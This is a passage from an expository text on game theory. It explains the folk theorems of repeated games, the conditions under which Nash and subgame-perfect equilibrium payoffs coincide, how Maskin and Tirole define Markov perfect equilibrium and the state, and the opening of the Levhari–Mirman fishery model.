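The strategies can still differ. Suppose the first player can stop the game and collect 1 from the second, or let it continue. If it continues, the second player can either take 1 from the first or take nothing. Under backward induction, the second player takes 1, so the first stops at once. But stopping is also a best reply if the second player plans to take nothing, so those strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, though not a subgame-perfect one.

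Non-credible threats do not change payoffs in these games. Whatever hurts one player helps the other, so the harshest punishment is also the punisher's best choice. If we replace a Nash equilibrium's suboptimal plans off the equilibrium path with subgame-perfect ones, deviating does not become more attractive, so Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium also give the same paths of play.

The argument works only with two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who never moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. If we do this to the entry game, the incumbent's threat to fight still supports a Nash equilibrium and is still not credible.

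### The minmax payoff

When interests are partly shared, punishing someone can be costly, so we need to know how severe a punishment can be. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies as well as possible. For player *i* it is

min over α₋ᵢ of [ max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ],

where *a*ᵢ is the player's action and α₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions, which they may randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 0, because the other player can defect and the best reply is to defect too. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, uses matching pennies to show why randomising matters. An opponent who must pick heads or tails for certain can't stop a player who anticipates the choice from winning 1. An opponent who tosses a fair coin holds the player to 0.

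The definition assumes that the opponents randomise independently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that two or more opponents could sometimes force a player's payoff lower by coordinating through a signal that the player cannot see. Like most of the literature, they exclude such coordination.

In any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, each player's average payoff is at least their minmax payoff, because a player can always choose a best reply to what the others are about to do. From here on, we subtract a constant from each player's payoffs so that everyone's minmax payoff is 0, and we state repeated-game payoffs as averages (discounted totals times 1 − δ).

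### The folk theorems

Folk theorems describe which average payoffs patient players can get in equilibrium. A payoff profile is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for example with a public coin toss. The Nash version states that *any feasible profile that pays every player more than the minmax payoff is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium, if δ is close enough to 1.*

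The proof uses the harshest trigger strategy. The players follow a path with the desired payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. If a player can earn at most *b* in a single round, deviating is worth at most (1 − δ)*b*, which approaches 0 as δ approaches 1.

Such a threat may not be credible. Consider an example from Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper, with the actions renamed.

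| | Other builds | Other wrecks |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Wreck | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player always does better by building than by wrecking. Wrecking holds the other player to the minmax payoff of 0, but the punisher loses 2 per round while the other keeps building, so wrecking hurts the punisher more than the target.

For players who do not discount, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, solved the problem with layers of punishment. The players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain, impose a longer punishment on anyone who fails to take part, and so on. This can fail with discounting. In the example, each layer must last longer than the one before, but rounds in the distant future count for too little.

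Fudenberg and Maskin solved the two-player case by having both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original path. A further deviation restarts the punishment. In the example, both players wreck during the punishment and get −1 per round, so both want to finish it and return to the original path.

With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. The players then minmax only the deviator and afterwards give everyone else a small permanent bonus. This requires a way to reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator, which Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Under this assumption, or with only two players, the folk theorem also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

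James Friedman had proved a simpler version in 1971. If a deviation leads to permanent play of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the punishment is automatically credible. Patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player the minmax payoff, so Friedman's result covers the same payoffs as the Nash version.

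These theorems assume that no round is known to be the last. Without that assumption, Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium can differ in strategies, paths and payoffs. Suppose the players in the building game meet exactly twice and do not discount. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, they build both times and each gets a total of 2. In another Nash equilibrium, both wreck in the first round and build in the second, and each gets a total of 0. Each threatens to wreck in the second round if the other builds in the first. A player who deviates gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in the second, so deviating brings no net gain.

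Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, trace this difference to the end of a long game. A Nash threat there requires only one equilibrium that pays everyone enough above the minmax payoff, while a subgame-perfect threat requires several equilibria, so that the players can switch to one that is worse for the deviator.

A joint account can make cooperation subgame perfect even in the last round of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose defecting gains a player 3, and the two players have paid into an account that is worth 8 at the end. They receive the money only if both propose the same split. They can agree on 4 each if nobody has defected, and otherwise on 8 for the victim and nothing for the defector. Proposing the agreed split is always a best reply, so the threat is credible. A defector would gain 3 but lose 4, so neither player has a reason to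 defect.

### Making Nash payoffs subgame perfect

The folk theorems describe equilibrium payoffs as the discount factor δ approaches 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, ask when the sets of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are identical at a fixed δ below 1.

*If for each player there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that pays that player exactly the minmax payoff, then the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs coincide.*

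1. Take any Nash equilibrium and keep its path.
2. Change the plans off the path. If player *i* is the first to deviate, everyone switches to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that pays *i* exactly 0. If several players deviate at once, the others ignore it, since no player can cause this alone.
3. In the original equilibrium, player *i* could get at least 0 from the round after a deviation onwards, and deviating still did not pay. Now the player gets exactly 0, so deviating is no more attractive than before.
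4. The punishments are themselves subgame perfect, so the new profile is too. Its payoffs are those of the original equilibrium.

The construction preserves the whole path and the payoffs, but not the strategies. Fudenberg and Maskin warn that the lemma does not make every Nash equilibrium subgame perfect. For example, with δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma relies on a threat that is not credible, while the trigger strategies produce the same path with a credible threat.

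The remaining task is to find the equilibria that the lemma requires. The 1990 paper first considers games in which every player would rather minmax someone else than receive the minmax payoff. To punish player *i*, the others minmax *i* in every round. If player *j* fails to take part, everyone switches to punishing *j*. Player *i* has nothing to gain by deviating, because *i* is already playing a best reply. If punishing gives *j* at least 1 per round and no action gives more than 5, refusing to punish is worth at most 5(1 − δ), so *j* takes part whenever δ is above 0.8. The minmax actions in this version must not be random, because players could not tell whether a punisher had used the right probabilities.

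In many games punishing costs more than this, as it does in the building game. The paper's second theorem covers such games under two conditions:

- The point at which every player gets exactly the minmax payoff lies in the interior of the set of feasible payoffs.
- Each player has an action that pays less than 0 when the others minmax that player.

If both conditions hold, the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs coincide for all δ above some threshold below 1. The proof uses a punishment state and a reward state for each player. In player *i*'s punishment state, the others minmax *i*, and *i* takes an action that loses *x* per round. After each round, a public random draw moves play to *i*'s reward state with probability *p*, where *i* receives an average of *v* from then on. If a player deviates in any state, play moves to that player's punishment state.

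Player *i* has to lose something during the punishment because a reward follows it. If *i* got 0 in each round of punishment, the reward would raise the average above the minmax payoff. The average is exactly 0 if

(1 − δ)*x* = δ*pv*, that is, if *p* = (1 − δ)*x*/(δ*v*).

In the building game with δ = 0.95, we can punish player 1 by having both players wreck, which gives each −1. In the reward state, a public draw determines whether both players build (with probability 3/4) or player 1 wrecks alone (with probability 1/4). The average payoffs are then 1/4 for player 1 and 3/4 for player 2. The formula gives *p* = 0.05/(0.95 × 0.25), or about 0.21.

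At the start of the punishment, player 1 then expects exactly 0 and player 2 expects 0.4. If player 1 builds instead of wrecking, the punishment restarts and is still worth 0 to player 1. If player 2 refuses to wreck, player 2 gets 0 in that round and then becomes the target, which is also worth 0. In the reward state, player 1 has the most reason to deviate when required to wreck alone, but complying is worth −0.1 + 0.2375 = 0.1375 and building is worth 0.05. With the roles reversed, the same plan holds player 2 to 0. The lemma therefore applies, so every Nash equilibrium path is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium path.

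If punishers must randomise, Fudenberg and Maskin adjust each punisher's later rewards according to the actions that punisher took, so that the punisher is indifferent between the actions being randomised over.

The two conditions are substantive. *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) studies a game that meets neither.

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
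|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Up | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: Down | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both minmax payoffs are 0. Player 2 can punish player 1 only by choosing Left, and loses 1 per round by doing so. Player 2 never gets more than player 1, so any reward to player 2 for punishing benefits player 1 at least as much.

Let *w* be player 1's lowest subgame-perfect payoff, and suppose the players are meant to choose Down and Right. Player 1 could gain 1 in that round by choosing Up. In a simplified version of the argument, *T* rounds of Left deter this only if (1 − δᵀ)*w* ≥ 1 − δ, and player 2 is willing to carry out those rounds only if δᵀ*w* ≥ 1 − δᵀ. Multiplying the two inequalities gives δᵀ*w*² ≥ 1 − δ, so *w* must be at least √(1 − δ).

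With δ = 0.98, player 1's lowest subgame-perfect payoff is about 0.14. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat to play Left forever, even if that threat is not credible, so player 1's payoff can be as low as (1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.02. Both lowest payoffs go to 0 as δ approaches 1, so they agree in the limit, but at δ = 0.98 they differ by a factor of about seven. Hörner and Takahashi also prove that such slow convergence is exceptional. For almost all payoffs, the distance between the subgame-perfect payoffs and their limit shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ.

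### Three players who want the same thing

With three or more players, the payoffs can differ even in the limit. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper, three players each choose A or B at the same time. Everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise.

The minmax payoff is 0, because two players can hold the third to 0 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Patient players can therefore get payoffs close to 0 in a Nash equilibrium. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose a public random draw determines play in each period. With probability 1/9 all three players choose A, and otherwise player 3 chooses B while the others choose A. If someone deviates, one of the other two chooses A and the other chooses B forever. When player 3 is supposed to choose B, switching to A gains 1 immediately, which is worth 0.1 as an average, but loses future payoffs worth 0.9 × 1/9, which is also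 0.1. Player 3 gains nothing by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1/9.

No subgame-perfect equilibrium pays less than 1/4, however patient the players are. The proof has two steps.

1. **In any round, some player can get at least 1/4.** Each player chooses A with some probability. At least two of the three probabilities must lie on the same side of one half (or equal it). If two players each choose A with probability at least one half, both choose A with probability at least 1/4, so the third player can get at least 1/4 by choosing A. If two players each choose B with probability at least one half, the third can do the same with B.
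2. **This puts a floor under the average.** Let *w* be the greatest lower bound on subgame-perfect payoffs. The player from step 1 can get at least 1/4 in the first round and at least *w* afterwards, because play after a deviation must also be subgame perfect. Every equilibrium therefore pays at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*w*. Since some equilibria pay as close to *w* as we like, *w* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*w*, and so *w* ≥ 1/4.

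If all three choose A or B with equal probability in every round, each gets exactly 1/4, so the bound is exact.

The folk theorem fails here because the players' interests are identical. Two players who punish the third lose just as much as the third does. Rewarding the punishers later does not solve this, because the deviator gets the reward too. They also cannot single out a punisher who refuses to take part. With only two such players, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) prove that the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs coincide for δ close enough to 1.

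Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that players' interests differ enough for punishment to work if no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one's are a rescaled version of the other's, for example twice as large plus a constant. Their condition is weaker than requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, and it only involves comparing players in pairs.

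The proof constructs a feasible payoff profile for each player, such that each player gets less from their own profile than from anyone else's. It starts with two profiles for each pair of players, one better for the first player and the other better for the second. Player *i*'s profile is a weighted average of all of these, with the largest weight on the one *i* likes least, the next largest on the one *i* likes second least, and so on. Everyone's profile uses the same weights in a different order, so *i*'s own profile is the worst of them for *i*. After punishing a deviator, the players move to the deviator's profile. A player who refuses to punish is punished next, and play then moves to that player's own profile, which is worse for them than the original deviator's.

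When some players do have equivalent payoffs, a player's minmax payoff may be too low to serve as the limit for subgame-perfect equilibrium. Wen replaced it with the effective minmax payoff, which is the lowest level to which players' actions can hold the best payoff that any one player with the same interests could get by deviating. In the matching game this is 1/4. Benoît and Krishna show that, in the limit, Nash payoffs extend down to the ordinary minmax payoff but subgame-perfect payoffs extend only down to the effective one. That result assumes that all players discount at the same rate. In *On effective minimax payoffs and unequal discounting*, Chen (2008) found that when discount factors differ, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give a player strictly less than the effective minmax payoff.

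Identical interests do not always prevent punishment, though. Abreu and colleagues note that the folk theorem can still hold if all the players with the same interests can be minmaxed at once. This happens if we add a fourth player to the matching game. If two players choose A and two choose B, everyone gets 0, and nobody can make all four choices match by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Repeating it forever is subgame perfect and holds every player to the minmax payoff, so by the lemma the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs are again the same at every δ.

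## What is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and what counts as the state?

The punishments in the folk theorems require players to remember a deviation even when it no longer affects anyone's payoffs. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players respond only to the state. This definition is easy to apply when a model includes an explicit state, but in other models we have to derive the state from the payoffs.

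### When the model specifies the state

In the stochastic game described earlier, two players face the better of two prisoner's dilemmas next period only if both cooperate now. We call the better dilemma the good state and the other the bad state.

| | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the good state | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
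| Payoff in the bad state | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Next state | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A Markov strategy specifies a player's behaviour in each state at each date. A stationary strategy specifies behaviour that depends only on the state, so each player here has only four pure stationary strategies.

Suppose all players use stationary strategies, and let *V*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s expected discounted payoff from now on when the state is *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming:

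*V*ᵢ(*s*) = E[ *u*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + δ*V*ᵢ(*s*′) ].

Here *a* stands for the actions that the strategies prescribe in state *s*, *s*′ is the next state, and E takes the average over anything random. The profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium if

*V*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ E[ *u*ᵢ(*s*, *b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) + δ*V*ᵢ(*s*′) ]

for every player *i*, every state *s* and every action *b*ᵢ. This is the one-shot deviation principle with states in place of histories. If 50 boats share a fishery with 10 possible stock levels and each boat chooses among 5 catch sizes, there are 50 × 10 × 5 = 2,500 inequalities to check, however long the game lasts. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), most research on how industries change over time uses this equilibrium concept.

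In the two-state game with δ = 0.9, suppose both players cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one. Then *V*(good) = 2 + 0.9*V*(good), so *V*(good) = 20, and *V*(bad) = 0. A player who defects in the good state gets 3 now and 0 afterwards. A player who cooperates alone in the bad state gets −1 now and 0 afterwards. Neither deviation increases the player's total payoff, so this is a Markov perfect equilibrium. It exists whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the trigger strategies in the repeated dilemma. The players do not need to remember a defection, because it changes the state.

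If they also cooperated in the bad state, *V*(bad) would be 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Defecting in the good state would then be worth 3 + 0.9 × 19 = 20.1, more than the 20 from cooperating, so cooperating in both states would not be an equilibrium. Defecting in both states is an equilibrium for every δ. A game can therefore have several Markov perfect equilibria. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, credits Fink and Takahashi with proving in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one equilibrium in stationary strategies.

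### Deviations may use the whole history

The equilibrium condition compares a stationary strategy with versions of it that change a single action. When the other players use stationary strategies, a player cannot do better by using a strategy that depends on more than the state.

To see why, hold the others' strategies fixed and take two histories that end in the same state. After both, player *i* has the same actions available, and the others will react in the same way to whatever happens next. Any plan that *i* could follow after one history would therefore earn the same after the other. So the most that *i* can get from now on depends only on the state. Call it *W*ᵢ(*s*). It satisfies

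*W*ᵢ(*s*) = max over *b*ᵢ of E[ *u*ᵢ(*s*, *b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) + δ*W*ᵢ(*s*′) ].

A player who chooses an action that attains this maximum in each state follows a stationary strategy that earns *W*ᵢ(*s*) from every state, so no strategy, with or without memory, can earn more. The player does not need to randomise either, as Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. The same argument covers Markov strategies that depend on the date, if we treat the date as part of the state.

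A Markov perfect equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when players may use any strategy, as *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) states. The concept restricts how players behave in equilibrium, but not which deviations they can consider.

If one player's strategy depends on payoff-irrelevant past events, the others may need to remember them too. When both players use trigger strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a past defection matters to each player only because it matters to the other. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", and Markov strategies exclude it.

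### A repeated game has only one state

Because the repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, a player's value from the next period onwards is the same number *V* whatever happens now. The equilibrium condition becomes

*u*ᵢ(*a*) + δ*V* ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) + δ*V*.

The term δ*V* cancels, which leaves the condition for a Nash equilibrium of a single round. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore permanent defection, however patient the players are. Gitmez notes that in a Markov perfect equilibrium of any repeated game, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every period.

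### Equilibrium from one starting point or from every state

Markov strategies do not by themselves rule out non-credible threats. For example, the entry game can be turned into a stochastic game with two states. While the challenger is out, the incumbent gets 2 per period, the challenger gets 0, and the challenger decides whether to enter in the next period. Once the challenger is in, it stays in, and the incumbent decides each period whether to acquiesce, which gives each player 1, or to fight, which gives the challenger −1 and the incumbent 0.

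Suppose the challenger is out at the start and never enters, and the incumbent's strategy is to fight whenever the challenger is in. Both strategies are stationary, and neither player gains by deviating at the start, so the profile is a Markov Nash equilibrium from this starting state. It is not Markov perfect, because the incumbent would get 1 more per period by acquiescing if the challenger were in.

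*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives practical reasons to care about unlikely states. Traffic on a network may surge, or a robot may drift off its planned path. Strategies that are optimal from the expected starting point may then be poor replies to each other.

The difference between Nash and perfect disappears if the game could start anywhere:

*If every state has positive starting probability, a stationary profile is a Nash equilibrium from that starting distribution if and only if it is Markov perfect.*

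In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal against the others' from every state, so it is also optimal on average over any starting distribution. For the converse, let μ(*s*) be the probability that the game starts in state *s*, and take a stationary profile that is a Nash equilibrium from μ.

1. Player *i* has a stationary strategy that earns the maximum *W*ᵢ(*s*) from every state *s*, as shown above.
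2. Switching to this strategy does not pay in a Nash equilibrium, so the sum of μ(*s*)[*W*ᵢ(*s*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*)] over all states is at most 0.
3. No term in the sum is negative, because *W*ᵢ(*s*) is the maximum. Every term must therefore be 0. Since μ(*s*) is positive, *V*ᵢ(*s*) = *W*ᵢ(*s*) in every state.
4. Every subgame begins in some state, and the others' strategies ignore how play got there. No player can therefore gain by deviating in any subgame.

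A Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies is certain to be subgame perfect if play reaches every state with positive probability, whereas for strategies in general, play must reach every history. In the entry example with δ = 0.9, suppose the challenger starts in the market with probability 0.01. The plan to fight then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the profile is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

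The result is weaker for approximate equilibria, in which players may forgo small gains. Even if no player can gain more than ε on average over the starting states, a player might still gain as much as ε/μ(*s*) in state *s*. With 100 equally likely starting states and ε = 0.01, that gain could be as large as 1. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore define the two kinds of approximate equilibrium separately.

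With a continuum of states, such as every possible quantity of fish, no distribution can give each state positive probability. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) gives a partial substitute for games without constraints. Suppose play has zero probability of moving into any set of states that has starting probability zero. Then any stationary Nash equilibrium from that starting distribution can fail to be optimal only on such a set, and changing the strategies there produces an equilibrium from every state. The change does not upset the equilibrium elsewhere because play has zero probability of entering those states later. The entry example does not meet this condition, since the challenger can move play into a state where the game never starts.

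Authors do not agree on names for these concepts. Daskalakis and colleagues call a stationary profile a "stationary Nash equilibrium" if it is optimal from a given distribution of starting states, and "perfect" if it is optimal from every state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use "stationary Nash equilibrium" for both, even within a single proposition. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) reserves plain "Nash equilibrium" for profiles that are optimal from every starting state. Comparing theorems from different papers therefore requires checking which starting states each one covers.

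### Deriving the state

So far we have taken the state as given by the model. If we could choose it freely, the Markov restriction would rule out very little. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we could define one state for "nobody has defected" and another for "somebody has", and the trigger strategies would count as Markov. Gitmez points out that if we treated every history as a separate state, every strategy would be Markov.

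Maskin and Tirole noted that economists had mostly chosen state variables case by case, and they set out to derive the state from the game itself. They assume that all players observe all past actions. They first partition the histories at each date into groups. A strategy respects the partition if it prescribes the same behaviour after any two histories in the same group.

A partition is consistent if players need to know only the current group whenever everyone else's strategy respects the partition. Two conditions must hold for any two histories in the same group:

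- Every player has the same actions available after both, now and later.
- If the other players' strategies respect the partition, each player has the same preferences after both over ways of continuing the game.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many consistent partitions. One puts every history in its own group. Another sorts histories into two groups by whether anybody has defected. If the other player looks only at whether anybody has defected, a player has no reason to look at anything more. A third puts all histories at each date into a single group, and it is consistent because a player can ignore the past if the other player does. In a fishery, putting all histories at each date into a single group is not consistent, because the stock limits what boats can catch whatever strategies their owners use.

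Maskin and Tirole take the coarsest consistent partition of histories, the one that distinguishes as few histories as possible, and define the state as the group containing the current history. In the repeated dilemma, this partition puts all histories at a given date in one group, so the trigger strategies are not Markov.

The definition requires that there be only one coarsest consistent partition. If there were two, *P* and *Q*, we could merge them by grouping any two histories connected by a chain in which each consecutive pair shares a group in *P* or in *Q*. For example, if *P* groups histories 1 and 2 and *Q* groups histories 2 and 3, the merged partition groups all three.

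Now suppose the other players' strategies respect the merged partition. They then treat all histories in a merged group alike, so they also respect *P* and *Q*. Since *P* and *Q* are consistent, a player's preferences stay the same at every step of the chain, and so are the same at both ends. The merged partition is therefore consistent. Unless *P* and *Q* are identical, it is also coarser than at least one of them, so there cannot be two different coarsest partitions. The argument works because when the other players' strategies depend on less of the history, a player has less of it to take into account.

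### When players need different partitions

Players may need to know different things about the past. In Maskin and Tirole's first example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and players 2 and 3 then move at the same time. Player 2 faces the same decision after A and B but a different one after C. Player 3 faces the same decision after B and C but a different one after A.

| | Histories that the player can treat alike | History that the player must tell apart |
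|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | A and B | C |
| Player 3 | B and C | A |

These separate partitions are consistent only because players 2 and 3 do not affect each other's decisions. If player 3's action affected what player 2 should do, player 2 would have to distinguish A from B, because player 3 may act differently after each. If player 2's action also affected what player 3 should do, player 3 would have to distinguish B from C, and both players would then need to distinguish all three histories.

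Maskin and Tirole prove that players who move in the same period all share one partition if each can affect the others' decisions. For example, if one of fifty firms has costs that depend on an old contract, and its price affects the other firms' best prices, the contract becomes part of the state for all fifty.

A past event can also be irrelevant in one period and relevant in the next. In another of their examples, three players move in turn, and player 1's choice affects player 3's decision but not player 2's. Player 2 can ignore player 1's choice because player 3's action does not affect what player 2 should do. If it did, player 2 would need to remember player 1's choice to predict player 3's action.

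### A test for equivalent histories

Checking every possible partition would be laborious. Maskin and Tirole offer a shorter test for whether two histories, *h* and *h*′, belong to the same state. The same actions must be available after both, now and later, and for each player *i* there must be a number α > 0 and a function β such that

*u*ᵢ(*h*′, *f*) = α*u*ᵢ(*h*, *f*) + β(*a*₋ᵢ)

for every possible future *f*. Here *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff from the whole game, and *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in the current period only.

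Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the player's choices. The added amount can depend on what the other players do in the current period, because player *i* moves at the same time and cannot influence their actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all histories at the same date count as the same state, because they differ only in the payoffs already received, which add a constant to each player's total.

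The added amount must not depend on the others' future actions, because those may be reactions to what player *i* does now. Suppose player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 then prefers to answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. Player 1's payoff depends on player 2's answer and on the earlier history:

| | Player 2 answers Left | Player 2 answers Right |
|---|---|---|
| After *h* | 1 | 0 |
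| After *h*′ | −1 | 1 |

The two rows differ by an amount that depends only on player 2's action. But player 1 should choose Top after *h* and Bottom after *h*′, so the histories are not equivalent. (The payoffs here are illustrative, but the differences between the rows match those in Maskin and Tirole's example.)

Two histories pass Gitmez's simpler test if players rank all sequences of actions the same way after both. That is not enough when outcomes are random. A player who gets 0, 1 or 3 from three outcomes prefers an even chance of the best and the worst, with an expected payoff of 1.5, to the middle outcome for certain. If the middle outcome gives 2 instead, the ranking of the three is unchanged, but the player now prefers the middle outcome to the gamble.

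If all players who move in the same period affect each other's decisions, histories that pass Maskin and Tirole's test are always equivalent. The converse requires further conditions, mainly that players moving in one period can affect the decisions of those moving in the next. Without this, equivalent histories can fail the test. For example, player 3's action may add 1 to player 2's payoff after one history and nothing after another. If player 3 ignores the past, player 2 cannot influence that action and can treat the two histories alike, even though they fail the test.

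What counts as the state can also depend on how we describe the actions. Gitmez considers a person who saves part of their wealth and whose payoff in each period is the logarithm of what they consume. If the action is an amount of money, wealth is part of the state, because a person with 100 cannot spend 150. If the action is a fraction of wealth, wealth is not part of the state, because doubling it doubles consumption in every period, which only adds the constant log 2 to every payoff. Maskin and Tirole mention that their definition could be extended to treat relabelled actions as the same, which would remove this discrepancy.

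They also concede that another definition is defensible, one that counts two decisions as equivalent if they have the same best replies, even if the player ranks the inferior actions differently. They consider the choice a matter of taste and report that both definitions give the same equilibria in every economic application they have seen.

### Dates and seasons

The partitions above compare only histories at the same date, so a Markov strategy may depend on the date, and in a game with a known end it usually has to. For example, a fishing crew in the last year of its licence has no reason to leave fish for the next year, even if the stock is the same as it was ten years earlier.

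Many infinite-horizon games look the same from every date. For these games, Maskin and Tirole allow histories from different dates to be grouped together, and a strategy that depends only on the group a history belongs to is stationary. According to *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013), this is natural when players discount payoffs, because subgames that start in the same state offer the same payoffs regardless of the date.

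The difference between Markov and stationary Markov strategies matters when a stage game has several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge every day, and each would rather wait than block the other. If one waits on even days and the other on odd days, their strategies are Markov but not stationary. In a stationary equilibrium, the drivers cannot take turns in this way, because the state is the same every day.

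In some games, conditions change in a repeating cycle. If fish grow faster in summer than in winter, a crew that decides every month needs to know the month and the stock, but not the year. A stationary strategy in such a game can depend on the position in the cycle. Equivalently, we can treat a whole year as one period, so that the game looks the same from every period.

### Can a tiny payoff change make everything relevant?

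Under this definition, an event is part of the state only if it affects future payoffs, however slightly. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, once anyone has defected, cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 3.001 instead of 3. The past defection now affects future payoffs, so it is part of the state. This change of 0.001 makes the trigger strategies a Markov perfect equilibrium when δ = 0.9, so each player can get 20 instead of 0.

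Maskin and Tirole raise this objection themselves, in a general form. If every player has at least three actions at each move, then for almost all payoffs no two histories are equivalent. Every strategy is then Markov, so Markov perfect equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium. Critics could say that the restriction rules out strategies only in exceptional games.

They reply that "minor causes should have minor effects". If a past event hardly affects payoffs, it should hardly affect behaviour. So in the altered game, we should keep only equilibria close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original game. This excludes the trigger strategies, under which a difference of 0.001 ends cooperation forever. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium after the change, so we keep it.

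The reply works only if such a nearby equilibrium exists. Maskin and Tirole prove that it usually does in games with a finite horizon. For a given specification of which histories are equivalent, the game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria for almost all payoffs that keep those histories equivalent. If those payoffs then change by a small enough amount, the new game has a Markov perfect equilibrium close to each of the original ones, even if the change makes previously irrelevant events relevant.

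The proof works backwards from the last period. Earlier theorems by Harsanyi and by Wu and Jiang establish the corresponding result for almost all one-period games. Maskin and Tirole replace the later periods with the payoffs from an equilibrium of those periods, then apply these theorems to the one-period game that remains.

The words "almost all" are necessary. In Maskin and Tirole's counterexample, player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 sees the choice and answers Left or Right. Player 2 slightly prefers Left after Up and Right after Down, so player 1 chooses Up. However slight the preference, this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the preference disappears, player 2 faces the same decision after Up and Down, so a Markov strategy must give the same answer to both. Player 1 then chooses Down. No equilibrium close to this one exists when player 2 has even a slight preference.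 Maskin and Tirole are not much concerned, because the failure requires player 2 to be exactly indifferent.

The theorem does not cover games with an infinite horizon, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although we can check directly that permanent defection is still an equilibrium of that game after the change. The theorem also does not imply that players would choose the nearby equilibrium. In the altered dilemma, both players would be better off with the trigger strategies, and the only reason to exclude those strategies is the principle about minor causes.

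## How far apart are the equilibria when many players share one resource?

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters. It was prompted by international disputes over fishing rights. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can work out how much the players catch under each kind of equilibrium, and how those amounts change when there are ten players instead of two.

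### The fishery

In each period, *n* players see the stock of fish *x* and choose their catches *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ at the same time. Whatever they leave grows by a factor *a*, so the next stock is

*x*′ = *a*(*x* − *c*₁ − … − *c*ₙ).

A player who catches *c* gets a payoff of log *c* (the natural logarithm), and all players have the discount factor δ. Levhari and Mirman used a different growth law, in which a remaining stock of *y* becomes *y*^α with α at most 1. Their law gives the same formulas for the players' shares, with αδ in place of δ.

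The players might together claim more fish than there are. Rouillon (2010), in *Optimal decentralized management of a natural resource*, remarks that the fishery literature largely ignores this problem. Here, each player can claim any amount up to the whole stock. If the claims add up to more than the stock, the players divide it in proportion to their claims and nothing is left. Every later catch is then 0, and because log 0 is minus infinity, everyone's total payoff is minus infinity too.

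This creates a trivial equilibrium in which every player always claims the whole stock. Nobody can save any fish alone, so nobody gains by deviating. We exclude this equilibrium because claiming everything gives a payoff of minus infinity whatever the others do, so a smaller claim is never worse and is better whenever the others leave something. Including it would also make cooperation too easy to support, since the threat of exhausting the stock would deter any deviation at any δ.

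### The joint optimum

Suppose the players choose their catches together to maximise the sum of their payoffs. For any total catch, an equal split is best, because the logarithm rises less and less steeply.

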